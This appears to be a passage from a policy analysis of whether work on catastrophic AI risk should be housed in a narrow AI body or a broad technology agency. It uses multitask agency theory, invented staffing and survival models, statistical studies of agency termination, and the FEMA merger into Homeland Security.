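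Officials' pay varies little with their performance, so many work hard to look capable to future employers, superiors or the public. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) uses a related model to show that multiple missions weaken this motive, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which of them the agency is actually pursuing. Unlike the director of a single-mission body, a director whose staff produced nothing on biological weapons can reply that they were busy with standards that year, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was a sensible choice or an excuse.

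Tirole (2022), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, summarises the result as "grasp all, lose all", meaning that adding tasks typically lowers an agency's total effort as well as dividing it. He was arguing against giving central banks and competition authorities responsibility for climate change and inequality. He expects an agency that receives new missions without new money to take resources from its core work, especially when the politicians who favour those missions also influence its leaders' careers. This could happen to an AI body even if the technology it covers stayed the same. For example, a minister worried about chatbots and children could add that subject to an AI safety institute's duties without increasing its budget.

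The reputation model applies less well to catastrophic risk than to inflation or consumer prices. A central bank with a narrow mission is accountable because everyone can look up the inflation rate. If an AI body's only mission is to prevent disasters, outsiders know what its staff are supposed to do but have little idea whether they are doing it well. Professional reputation may partly make up for this, since other specialists can judge a test method or a technical paper even when the public cannot.

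### An invented agency with 100 staff

A small calculation shows how quickly neglect can grow. The agency and all its numbers are invented. It has 100 staff, and its director divides them among several tasks to earn as much political reward as possible. A task with x staff earns

w × 2√x

where w is the reward attached to that kind of work. The square root represents diminishing returns: it takes four times the staff to double the reward. The director gains by moving people until one more person would earn the same on every task. One more person earns about w/√x, so √x must be proportional to w, and x to w².

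Because the reward is squared, a modest difference in reward becomes a large difference in staff. If work on catastrophic risk brings half the reward of each visible task, its weight is 0.25, compared with 1 for each visible task.

| Visible rival tasks | Staff on catastrophic risk at half reward | Staff on catastrophic risk at equal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 |
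| 9 | 3 | 10 |

When four other tasks compete for staff, competition alone cuts the task's staff from 100 to 20, and its lower reward cuts them further to 6. This is milder than Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, in which the unmeasured task gets nothing, because here the task still earns some reward and the first few people assigned to it are the most productive.

The formula does not depend on which technology a task involves. If the four visible tasks are quantum computing, gene synthesis, drones and communications networks, the agency is a broad technology body. If they are fraud, child safety, workplace software and tests of foreign models, it is a narrow AI body. In both cases, it has about 6 people on catastrophic AI risk. A broad body would probably have more visible tasks, but also more staff. With 12 visible tasks and 400 staff, it would assign about 8 people to catastrophic AI risk,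 slightly more than the smaller AI-only body.

A legislature could override the director by reserving, for example, 40 posts for catastrophic risk. That would work in either kind of body, as long as someone checked what those 40 people worked on. The calculation also assumes that the director cares only about political rewards. A director who feared an AI catastrophe would give the work a higher w. If w were 2 and there were four rivals, the work would get 50 staff. The choice of director could therefore matter more than the number of technologies the agency covers.

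### When it helps to combine tasks

Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, asked when a legislature should give two tasks to one agency and when it should create two agencies. In his model, each task either succeeds or fails, and spending more on it makes success more likely. The legislature sees only the outcomes, so a combined agency can move money between the tasks unseen. But the legislature can promise rewards for success, such as lighter oversight or a larger budget next time.

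If the legislature cannot promise such rewards, it never gains by combining the tasks, because it can give each separate agency exactly enough money for the work it wants done. Even with rewards, separation is better if the agency is at least as keen on one of the tasks as the legislature is, because a combined agency would shift money towards its favourite. Ting applies this to the American military. The Air Force prefers to strike targets far behind the front, so it might neglect support for ground troops if it alone had to provide it. Similarly, a technology agency whose staff love innovation might be poorly suited to work on catastrophic risk.

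Combining the tasks makes sense when the agency wants to do less on both than the legislature wants. The legislature can then offer a bonus that the agency earns only if both tasks succeed. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more worthwhile, because one success alone earns little. But in most years no AI catastrophe will happen whatever officials do. The agency would therefore appear to succeed at preventing one almost every time, and the bonus would depend almost entirely on the other task.

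Ting deliberately leaves out any savings or shared knowledge from combining tasks, which are the main practical reasons for a broad agency. Legislators who want those savings might try to protect the AI money inside a broad agency with a separate budget line, but Ting's account of California's transport department suggests that this would be difficult. In the 1990s, state legislators tried to make the department spend money as they wished by imposing a new accounting system, with limited success.

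### Capture, flexibility and overlap

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) also models regulatory capture, in which an agency may identify with the firm it regulates or with groups outside the industry. The model does not compare broad and narrow agencies, so R Street's case against a single-industry regulator needs the further claim that officials who deal with one industry hear mostly from its companies, depend on them for information and may want to work for them later. In an agency that covers several industries, companies have to compete for influence, which helps the public if their interests differ.

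A body captured by industry may last a long time because companies have no reason to attack it, so its survival would be weak evidence that it was working on catastrophic risk. A small AI office that relied on safety researchers for staff and advice might instead come to share their priorities, and stay focused on catastrophic risk even if ministers lost interest.

Flexibility is a stronger point in favour of breadth. Suppose a government has 100 specialists for two technologies and cannot know in advance which will turn out to be dangerous. Two narrow bodies with 50 people each can put only 50 on the dangerous one. A broad body can move all 100, and with the same square-root returns as before it gets about 41% more done. This assumes that the staff can do either job, but a virologist cannot quickly become an AI researcher. Tirole concedes that narrow missions work badly when something unexpected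 happens, and he thinks central banks were right to go beyond their usual role in financial crises. But a director who responded to political rewards could also use the power to reassign staff to move everyone off the AI team.

A government can also create overlapping bodies as insurance. If each of two bodies has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. Bodies that rely on the same companies for access or use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. People may also work less hard if they expect someone else to catch the problem. If each body became careless enough to miss half of the dangerous models, both would miss 25% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated, compared with 20% for one careful body. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows formally that this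 kind of free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models agencies that have goals of their own. Overlap can help a political leader whose goals differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency already wants roughly what the leader wants. It may also be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. For AI, the case for a second body is therefore strongest when officials in the first care little about catastrophic risk and are hard to replace. Tirole worries that if several bodies share a problem, each can blame the others and none is really accountable.

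Overlap does not require a broad body. A government could have a broad body repeat some of a narrow AI body's tests, but it could also have two narrow bodies in different departments. The argument is against relying on one organisation, whatever its mandate.

### Combining attention and survival

A body's total contribution depends on how much it works on catastrophic AI risk each year and on how many years it lasts. Let B be its yearly budget, a the share that goes to catastrophic AI risk, and h its hazard rate. It does B × a units of work a year, and with a constant hazard its expected life is 1/h years. So:

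expected lifetime work = B × a / h

Over the first T years only, if closure can come at any moment, the expected work is:

(B × a / h) × (1 − e^(−hT))

The table compares two invented bodies. The narrow one is small, focused and fragile, while the broad one is large, distracted and durable.

| | Narrow AI body | Broad technology body |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, B | 100 | 400 |
| Share for catastrophic AI risk, a | 0.6 | 0.05 |
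| Work per year, B × a | 60 | 20 |
| Hazard rate, h | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Expected work in 5 years | 236 | 93 |
| Expected work in 20 years | 519 | 301 |
| Expected lifetime work | 600 | 667 |

The broad body does slightly more over its lifetime, but the narrow one does about two and a half times as much in the first five years. With these numbers, the broad body takes about 77 years to catch up. Someone who expects the greatest danger soon would choose the narrow body, while someone who cares equally about every future year would choose the broad one.

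The result is very sensitive to the share of its budget that the broad body spends on catastrophic AI risk. If that share were 10% instead of 5%, the broad body would catch up in about 13 or 14 years. Above 15%, it would do more than the narrow body from the first day. Diminishing returns also help the broad body. If the value of a year's work grows with the square root of the money spent, the narrow body's extra spending adds less, and the broad body catches up in about 20 years even with a 5% share.

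The formula uses the organisation's hazard rate, but it should use the rate at which the AI work ends. Suppose the broad body also has a 5% chance each year of closing its AI programme while continuing its other work. The AI work then ends at a rate of 8% a year, and its expected total drops from 667 to 250. The narrow body's total could be too low, because its work might continue after it closes. If another agency took over the staff and carried on as before in half of its closures, the work would end at only 5% a year, and the expected total would double to 1,200. Statistical studies of agency survival can supply hazard rates for organisations, but those rates don't show what happened to a particular programme inside them.

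The values of a and h are also related. A body that spends most of its money on invisible work has little to show politicians when its budget comes up, so more attention to catastrophic risk may shorten its life. Its director might reasonably take on some popular tasks to protect it. If the narrow body in the table cut its share from 60% to 40%, its expected lifetime work would stay at 600 if its hazard rate also fell from 10% to about 6.7%. But it would do about 66 fewer units of work over the first five years.

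## Statistical studies of which agencies survive

The comparison of two hypothetical bodies depended heavily on their assumed hazard rates. Political scientists have estimated real rates by listing hundreds of agencies, recording when each began and ended, and checking which features the survivors had in common. Their lists cover American and British agencies, from wartime offices to food regulators. All the lists end before governments founded the AI institutes.

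### How often agencies close

In an early count, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that about 15% of the earlier group no longer existed. Spread evenly over 50 years, that is a hazard of only about 0.3% a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, explains why this figure is too low. Kaufman's two snapshots missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. He also looked only at bodies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. The snapshots could miss many New Deal agencies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, list 63 federal bodies created during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. By their dates, 43 had ended before 1973, including the Civilian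 Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration.

Lewis avoided this problem by listing agencies created between 1946 and 1997, whether or not they survived. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies, and left out advisory commissions and research institutions. Of his 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He reports this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) gives 59% for almost the same agencies.

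*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) tracked 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008 and recorded 420 terminations. Arm's-length bodies do public work at some distance from ministers.

Dividing the number of terminations by the number of agency-years (one agency-year is one agency existing for one year) gives a rough average hazard.

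| Study | Bodies | Terminations | Agency-years | Rough hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, US agencies created 1946–97 | 423 | 251 | 6,477 | 3.9% |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal bodies | 63 | 47 | 1,854 | 2.5% |
| Greasley and Hanretty, UK bodies | 723 | 420 | 5,713 | 7.4% |

At a constant annual termination rate of 3.9%, an agency has about a 67% chance of lasting ten years. At 7.4%, the chance is a little under half. The British rate is higher partly because advisory committees, which Lewis excluded, make up almost half of the agency-years, and partly because Greasley and Hanretty count more kinds of change as terminations. The New Deal rate is low because 16 long-lived survivors, such as the Social Security Administration, account for more than 60% of the agency-years. The 3% assumed for the broad body is close to the American average, while the 10% assumed for the narrow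 one is higher than the British rate.

### Statutory basis and size

To find out which agencies were most at risk, Lewis used a Cox model. It assumes that all agencies share a baseline hazard, which may change with age, and that each feature of an agency multiplies this baseline by a fixed amount:

hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(b1x1 + b2x2 + ...)

Here x1 is 1 if the agency has the first feature and 0 if it does not, and b1 is estimated from the data. A negative b lowers the hazard. For agencies that Congress created by statute, Lewis estimates b at −0.73. Since e^−0.73 is 0.48, these agencies had about half the hazard of otherwise similar agencies created by executive action. His standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.63 for this hazard ratio.

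Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed 395 of these agencies and distinguished between kinds of executive action. They estimated that a statutory agency's hazard of termination was about 65% lower than that of an agency created by executive order, and about half that of an agency created by a single department's order. The second comparison fits the US institute better, because the institute began inside the Commerce Department without an act of Congress. In the invented comparison, halving the narrow body's hazard would raise its expected lifetime work well above the broad body's.

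Statutes may not cause all of this difference. Congress passes laws for agencies that many of its members want, and popular agencies would probably last longer even without a statute. Lewis controlled for which parties held power but not for how strongly legislators supported each agency. He also classified agencies by how they began, so his estimate does not directly cover a bill like Obernolte's, which would give a statutory basis to a body that already exists.

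The New Deal evidence is weaker. The 25 bodies that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 years for the rest, but Boin and colleagues found no clear effect of creation by law after accounting for the bodies' other features.

A broad technology body is likely to be larger than a narrow one, but Lewis found no clear evidence that size alone protects an agency. He first measured size by whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget. Agencies with a line had a hazard about 13% lower, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a third lower to 12% higher. He also found no clear effect from the size of an agency's first budget, using the 247 agencies with figures. Both measures are crude, since neither captures later growth or the number of staff.

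### Changes of government

The coalition that creates an agency usually defends it, and opponents who failed to stop its creation may try to close it when they win power. Lewis found that an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The hazard was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, which leaves an agency's defenders no branch of government they can use to block its closure.

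The risk was greatest when one party had full control at the agency's creation and the other party had full control later. Lewis says that this raises the hazard by 236%, and elsewhere by more than 260% in the first year of a new administration. His published coefficients imply something different:

| Condition | b | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| House controlled by a different party than at creation | −0.14 | 0.87 |
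| President from a different party than at creation | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| All three together (extra effect) | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| Total | 1.58 | 4.85 |

A multiplier of 4.85 is an increase of 385%. Lewis seems to have added the separate percentages, but effects in a Cox model multiply. The increases of 51%, 75% and 112% sum to 238%, and another 22% for a new administration brings the total to 260%.

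The 385% increase is relative to a divided government in which neither the House nor the presidency has changed party. An agency founded under one party's full control would rarely face that situation, because the government would normally still be united if neither had changed party. The fairer comparison is with the founding party still in full control, where the hazard multiplier is 1.75. Compared with that, full turnover raises the hazard by about 177% (4.85 / 1.75 = 2.77).

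The US institute began in November 2023 under a Democratic president and a Republican House. When Republicans took the presidency and both chambers in January 2025, the second and third rows of the table applied, which together multiply the hazard by about 2.6. When Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, united government will end and the multiplier will fall to about 1.5. These figures are rough because an AI institute in the 2020s may not face the same politics as the average agency of the late twentieth century.

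Governments also close agencies that their own party created. A Democratic president and Congress ended 83% of the New Deal bodies that closed, although Democrats had created them all. Many of these bodies dealt with poverty and unemployment, which had eased by the 1940s. In Lewis's data, a Democratic president and Congress accounted for only 45% of the closures.

In Britain a change of party seems to matter much less. Greasley and Hanretty measured how far the current government was from the one that founded each body on a left–right scale, and the estimated effect of this distance was almost exactly zero. They had expected a large effect, since a British government with a majority can close a body far more easily than an American president can. However, they found that right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones when public debt was at an average level, whoever had founded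 the bodies.

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers the executive agencies that delivered services for British ministries from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that received heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to close.

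The UK institute is part of a ministry, so these agencies are probably a better guide to its prospects than arm's-length bodies. If so, a new minister from the same party could threaten it as much as an election defeat. Good test results might not save it, and its fame might even be a disadvantage.

### Insulation from politicians

In 2004 Lewis tested whether agencies last longer when the law limits the president's influence over them. This time he modelled how long agencies last, so a positive b means a longer life. The table converts some of his estimates into multiples of the typical lifespan.

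| Feature | b | Typical lifespan multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Law limits how many leaders come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Regulates | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

Having a board shortens an agency's life unless the board's members have some protection, such as fixed terms or a limit on how many can come from one party. An agency whose board has both protections has a combined coefficient (b) of 0.90, so it lasts about two and a half times as long as an agency with a single head and neither protection. A president who can dismiss all five members of a commission controls it almost as firmly as they would control an agency with one director.

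Lewis thinks that insulated agencies survive because they stay close to what Congress wants. Views differ sharply from one president to the next, while the middle of Congress moves slowly. He had no measure of what the agencies did, so he assumed that they stay close to Congress. Some estimates also rest on few cases, as only 23 agencies had a limit on how many members could come from one party. The fixed-term effect is only weakly significant.

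He estimates that a regulator has about a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies, which is relevant to the choice between testing and regulating. His data cover just 52 years, so that forecast depends mostly on his model. Greasley and Hanretty also found that British regulators had about half the hazard of termination of bodies that represent consumers or other groups. Bodies that provide expert advice had a hazard about 24% lower than those representative bodies, but that result was weaker, and the data could not show that regulators outlast expert bodies.

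Among the New Deal bodies, the effect of insulation changed with age. Boin and colleagues call a body independent if it had no other organisation above it. In their fullest model, independence multiplied the hazard of termination by about 3.2 in the second year of life but by about 0.2 in the twentieth. It began to lower the hazard after about five and a half years. Boards also raised the hazard at first and began to lower it after about six and a half years.

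If the same is true of AI bodies, a new standalone AI agency would be most exposed in its early years. A government might do better to start the body inside a host and make it independent later. But Boin and colleagues estimated 20 coefficients from only 47 terminations. They argue that their 1,854 yearly observations make the conclusions robust, but more observations of the same 63 bodies do not add terminations. The New Deal was also an emergency programme, and some of its independent boards had temporary tasks, such as settling labour disputes in the steel and textile industries.

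The same data are relevant to the seven-year limit that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put on its evaluation programme. Eleven of the New Deal bodies had a fixed end date or a fixed budget, yet they lasted almost 22 years on average. Boin and colleagues suggest that critics may leave such a body alone because they expect it to disappear, while its staff have a strong reason to prove their worth. But Lewis estimated in 2002 that agencies with a temporary purpose were almost four times as likely as others to be terminated at any given time. His category includes agencies whose job could be finished, such as selling off the assets of failed banks, whereas preventing AI catastrophes is an ongoing job.

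### The risk at different ages

Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination first rises, peaks at around five years and then falls. In their year-by-year estimates, the odds of termination in year five were about twice those in year one. By year ten, the odds had fallen by more than half. Many scholars had believed instead that an agency is in most danger just after its creation and becomes steadily safer as it gains supporters.

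They explain this with a model of how politicians learn. Politicians hear little about most agencies until there is a scandal or a serious failure. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians do not act on the first piece of bad news. After a few years they have seen enough to close the worst agencies, and they come to trust those that have stayed out of trouble.

The evidence that an agency's risk of termination eventually falls is stronger than the evidence that it rises at first. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference between years one and five is only borderline statistically significant, and the risk in year two appears as high as in year five. The evidence for the rise is stronger in models that fit a smooth curve to the data. The American and British AI institutes both reached their third anniversary in November 2026, so they are in the high-risk period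 whether or not the risk rises at first.

The theory applies less well to a body that works on catastrophic AI risk. Years without bad news are weak evidence that such a body is doing its job, so politicians who took a quiet record as proof of quality could keep an ineffective one for decades. They could also close a good one over a small embarrassment, because they would have no other news to judge it by.

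Carpenter and Lewis also found that budget deficits protect agencies. In their data, the hazard of termination was about 50% higher when the budget balance was $102 billion better. To close an agency, a government has to pay for severance and relocation, and it usually has to give the agency's duties to someone else, although politicians often justify closures as a way to save money. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that higher public debt increased the risk for bodies in their third to seventh years but reduced it for very young and older ones. A tight budget is therefore an unreliable sign that an AI institute is about to close.

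### When a renamed body counts as dead

All these results depend on what the researchers counted as a termination. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The US institute has changed its name twice and taken on different tasks, but it has stayed inside NIST, so under Lewis's rule it has never been terminated. Other researchers' rules lead to different conclusions.

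| Rule | What counts as an ending | US institute after two renamings |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | The boundary around the group disappears | Alive |
| Lewis | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | Alive |
| Boin and colleagues | Abolition, merger or split; in doubtful cases, a new name, structure and leadership | Depends on how far its structure and leadership changed |
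| Greasley and Hanretty | Any clear break in identity, including a new name | Ended twice |

Greasley and Hanretty use a broad definition of termination because they are interested in reputation. In their view, an agency builds trust under its name, and a government that changes the name loses some of that trust. Lewis is more interested in whether the organisation persists. His rule for new agencies is looser than his rule for terminations, since it requires only a new name and different functions. A coder applying his rules strictly could therefore record a new agency in 2025 without recording the old one as terminated.

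A survival table that used Lewis's rule would show three unbroken years for the US institute, but not that it had dropped "safety" from its name or that its tasks now include assessing foreign competition. The same rule would count Britain's Food Standards Agency as having survived the 2010 election. The new government considered abolishing it, then kept it but moved its work on food labelling and authenticity back to ministries. Three years later, horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

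Counts of terminated agencies can just as easily make a reorganization look like the end of an agency's work. In 1995 Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its functions. It closed the National Biological Service the same year, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis's method counts both as terminations. It also counts four drug-enforcement agencies that the government replaced with the larger Drug Enforcement Administration, although supporters of drug enforcement were pleased with the result. If Congress created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and moved the US institute into it under a new name with new duties, the method would count the institute as terminated, even if twice as many people then worked on catastrophic risks.

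*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares earlier studies and concludes that researchers should study the different transitions organisations go through. For AI bodies, that would mean recording renamings, moves, mergers and changes of task separately. It would also help to include small units. Lewis left out programmes and offices too small for the *Manual*, so a unit within a larger agency, such as the US institute, might be missing from his data.

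### Breadth of mandate

None of these researchers recorded how many subjects an agency covered, so their studies cannot show whether narrow or broad bodies last longer. They compared agencies by legal origin, leadership, purpose, size and distance from politicians. A regulator of one product and a regulator of a whole economy could fall into the same category. The Cato Institute's review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* describes research on regulators with two missions, but that research concerns how well they perform, not how long they last.

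Mergers would complicate any attempt to add breadth to these models. Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council closed in 2003 after its industry shrank and a review criticised it. The Horticultural Development Council took over its work and survived. In the same year, the government replaced the Independent Television Commission with Ofcom, a communications regulator that also took over the functions of four other bodies. When a government merges narrow bodies into a broad one, the narrow ones count as terminated and the broad one as alive, even if the same specialists continue their work. A simple comparison would therefore make narrow bodies look more fragile than their work was.

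The researcher would also need a lot of terminations. With equal numbers of narrow and broad agencies, a standard formula for the number required is:

terminations needed ≈ 31 / (ln r)²

Here r is the ratio of the two hazard rates, and the formula assumes that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If narrow agencies had a 50% higher hazard, the researcher would need about 190 terminations, so Lewis's 251 would be enough. If their hazard were 25% higher, the researcher would need about 630. Studying only technology agencies would make the comparison more relevant to AI but leave far fewer cases.

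The effect of an agency's breadth would also be hard to separate from the effect of its legal basis, because a minister can set up a small, single-subject unit in a few weeks, while a large agency with many duties usually needs an act of the legislature.

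## Studies of attention inside agencies with several missions

An agency can survive for decades while its work on one risk dwindles to almost nothing, so survival rates are a poor measure of attention. Political scientists have studied attention separately, by counting hearings, staff and money. Most of their evidence is American, and much of it concerns Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. After each disaster, critics blamed the government for giving one organisation too many missions.

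### Why priorities stay fixed and then jump

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, start from the premise that a person can concentrate on only one thing at a time. An organisation can work on thousands of subjects simultaneously by giving them to different specialists. But large changes usually need the approval of leaders, who can take up only a few subjects at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call the specialists' work parallel processing and the leaders' work serial processing.

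While the leaders are busy elsewhere, specialists make small adjustments and errors build up. Suppose a growing risk means an agency needs two more specialists every year, but its leaders act only when the shortage reaches 20. Staff numbers stay flat for ten years and then jump by 20. On average the agency is about ten people short, and the shortage is worst just before the leaders notice.

The threshold moves. Jones and Baumgartner argue that a warning may prompt action in a quiet year and none in a crowded one. Governments can also overreact to weak evidence, as in the American attack on Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction. The theory therefore cannot predict when a jump will come, but it predicts the overall pattern. If governments responded in proportion to new information, their yearly budget changes would roughly follow a bell curve. In US federal budgets since the Second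 World War, Jones and Baumgartner found more very small and very large changes than a bell curve would predict.

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that institutions created during a burst of attention often remain after the public has lost interest. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together. If Baumgartner and colleagues are right, an AI body founded while people are worried could keep some attention on AI after the worry fades.

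In a broad technology body, according to the theory, the danger is at the top. AI specialists can carry on with routine work, but they need the director's attention for anything large, and they compete for it with specialists in every other technology. In a narrow AI body they have their own director, but that director still needs the attention of a minister or president, so the bottleneck moves up a level rather than disappearing. The theory is less clear about which kinds of agency change most abruptly. Workman, Robinson and Bark collected data on agencies' regulatory agendas to study this question in *Organisation, information processing, and policy change in US federal bureaucracies* (2024).

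### A disaster agency in a department built around terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) dates from 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) describes it as the government's central coordinator for disaster response. According to Perrow's *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006), FEMA was small before 2001, and its concern with terrorism was limited to domestic political radicals.

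After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed FEMA in March 2003. *The Paradox of Agency Issue Attention* (May and Workman 2009) calls this the largest federal reorganisation since 1946. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones 2008) studies how agencies respond to this kind of "agenda disruption", in which a new issue upsets their existing priorities. The merger resembles a natural experiment because FEMA kept its old job but joined a department with a different main concern.

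Grants provide the clearest evidence of a shift. In July 2005, a month before Katrina, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's grants to first responders, such as fire crews and paramedics. Almost three-quarters of the money that year went to three programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios involved attacks, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic.

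However, GAO also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities first responders needed would be useful in both attacks and other emergencies. A fire crew that trains for a chemical attack also learns to deal with a chemical spill. The grant figures therefore overstate how much preparedness for natural disasters suffered.

FEMA was also short of staff. According to a Senate committee's 2006 report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, 15 to 20% of its posts were vacant before the storm. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, complained to Congress that the department had taken money from the agency's operating budget. FEMA's total budget can't show whether he was right, because Congress adds relief money after large disasters, so the total can rise while spending on planning falls.

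FEMA's specialists had recognised the danger to New Orleans. In 2004 the agency funded Hurricane Pam, an exercise that simulated a powerful hurricane flooding the city. Officials had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck in August 2005. A month earlier, the department's secretary had announced that he would move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to another part of the department. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's account, in which specialists can understand a problem long before leaders act on it.

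*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) offers a more political explanation. President George W. Bush first opposed a new homeland security department, then proposed one much larger than anyone else had. The plan gave many agencies new security duties without additional budgets, forcing them to take resources from their older work. Cohen and colleagues argue that Bush wanted this partly for domestic policy reasons unrelated to security, and that security suffered.

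The president's motives are hard to prove. Whatever the motive, an unfunded duty can take resources away from an agency's older work, as one would expect from Tirole's argument about new missions without new money.

The Coast Guard also joined the Department of Homeland Security and became its largest bureau. Cuéllar reports in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that budget changes and new missions constrained the Coast Guard's environmental and safety regulation. A bipartisan group of legislators had foreseen this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

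The merger may have reduced one kind of political interference. *The Political Economy of FEMA* compares disaster spending across states after the merger but before Katrina. States with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more money than others, but states that mattered politically to the president still received more disaster declarations. The Mercatus Center attributes the decline in congressional influence to extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight. FEMA may also have lost defenders, since the members who had steered money to their own states had a reason to care about the agency.

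### Other explanations for the failure

Many people blamed Brown himself. The American Prospect (2025) calls him an unqualified head who mangled the response. City and state officials also made serious mistakes. For example, the mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation less than a day before the storm arrived. The levees failed partly because of their design, which was the responsibility of the Army Corps of Engineers, not FEMA.

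FEMA's earlier record also makes it difficult to blame the merger alone. The agency was independent in 1992, when its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida drew fierce criticism. It improved later in the 1990s under a director with emergency management experience, while remaining independent. In 2004, after the merger, it handled four hurricanes that hit Florida within about six weeks. The merger may have done little harm to FEMA's response to familiar disasters and more to its preparation for an extreme one, but a single catastrophe is too little evidence to be sure.

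Terrorism would probably have taken attention from other work even without a merger. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) stayed in the Justice Department, yet the department's inspector general found that the FBI used over 2,000 fewer field agents on traditional crime in 2004 than in 2000. Many had moved to counter-terrorism. The FBI, a large organisation with a broad mandate, had turned quickly to a threat that had previously received much less of its time.

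### What Congress changed in 2006

After Katrina, Congress left FEMA inside the department but gave it more legal protection. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 made FEMA a distinct entity and restricted the secretary's power to take away its functions. It required the administrator to have emergency management experience and at least five years of executive experience, and it let the administrator advise the president directly in a disaster. It also returned most preparedness work to FEMA, along with the large grant programmes for terrorism preparedness.

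The reform broadened FEMA's mandate and left the agency inside the Department of Homeland Security. Congress tried to protect FEMA's work on natural disasters through rules about the agency's functions and leadership. A legislature could use similar rules to protect an AI team inside a broad technology agency.

The 2002 act that created the Department of Homeland Security barred the secretary from substantially reducing the Coast Guard's missions outside homeland security, and required the inspector general to review its performance of them every year. Those reviews could use records of how many hours ships, boats and aircraft spent on each mission. Few agencies have such a direct measure of attention. An AI body could similarly record staff hours and computing time for each kind of risk, and an outside auditor could check the records.

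Legal protection has limits, however. Twenty years after Katrina, The American Prospect described another unqualified leader at FEMA, the kind of appointment the reforms had aimed to prevent, and a disaster response that had slipped back towards the improvisation of the years before 1979. Knapp's *Managing an Administrative Emergency* argues for making FEMA independent, although FEMA was independent when it responded poorly to Hurricane Andrew.

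### Regulators that also do other work

Case studies tend to begin with disasters, so they can make agencies with several missions look worse than they are. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, avoided this problem by comparing 144 US federal agencies. He used ratings of 1,062 programmes from 2002 to 2008. White House budget officials had scored each programme from 0 to 100 on how well it achieved its goals, with some input from the agency that ran it. Carrigan averaged each agency's scores, giving more weight to programmes that spent more.

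| Kind of agency | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does nothing else | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points below all the others combined. The gap was about the same after Carrigan accounted for funding and political leanings, and it remained when he compared agencies within the same department. In the table, mixed agencies scored about 24% lower than pure regulators, not 32% lower as the Cato Institute reports. The 32% figure is how much higher the pure regulators scored than the mixed agencies.

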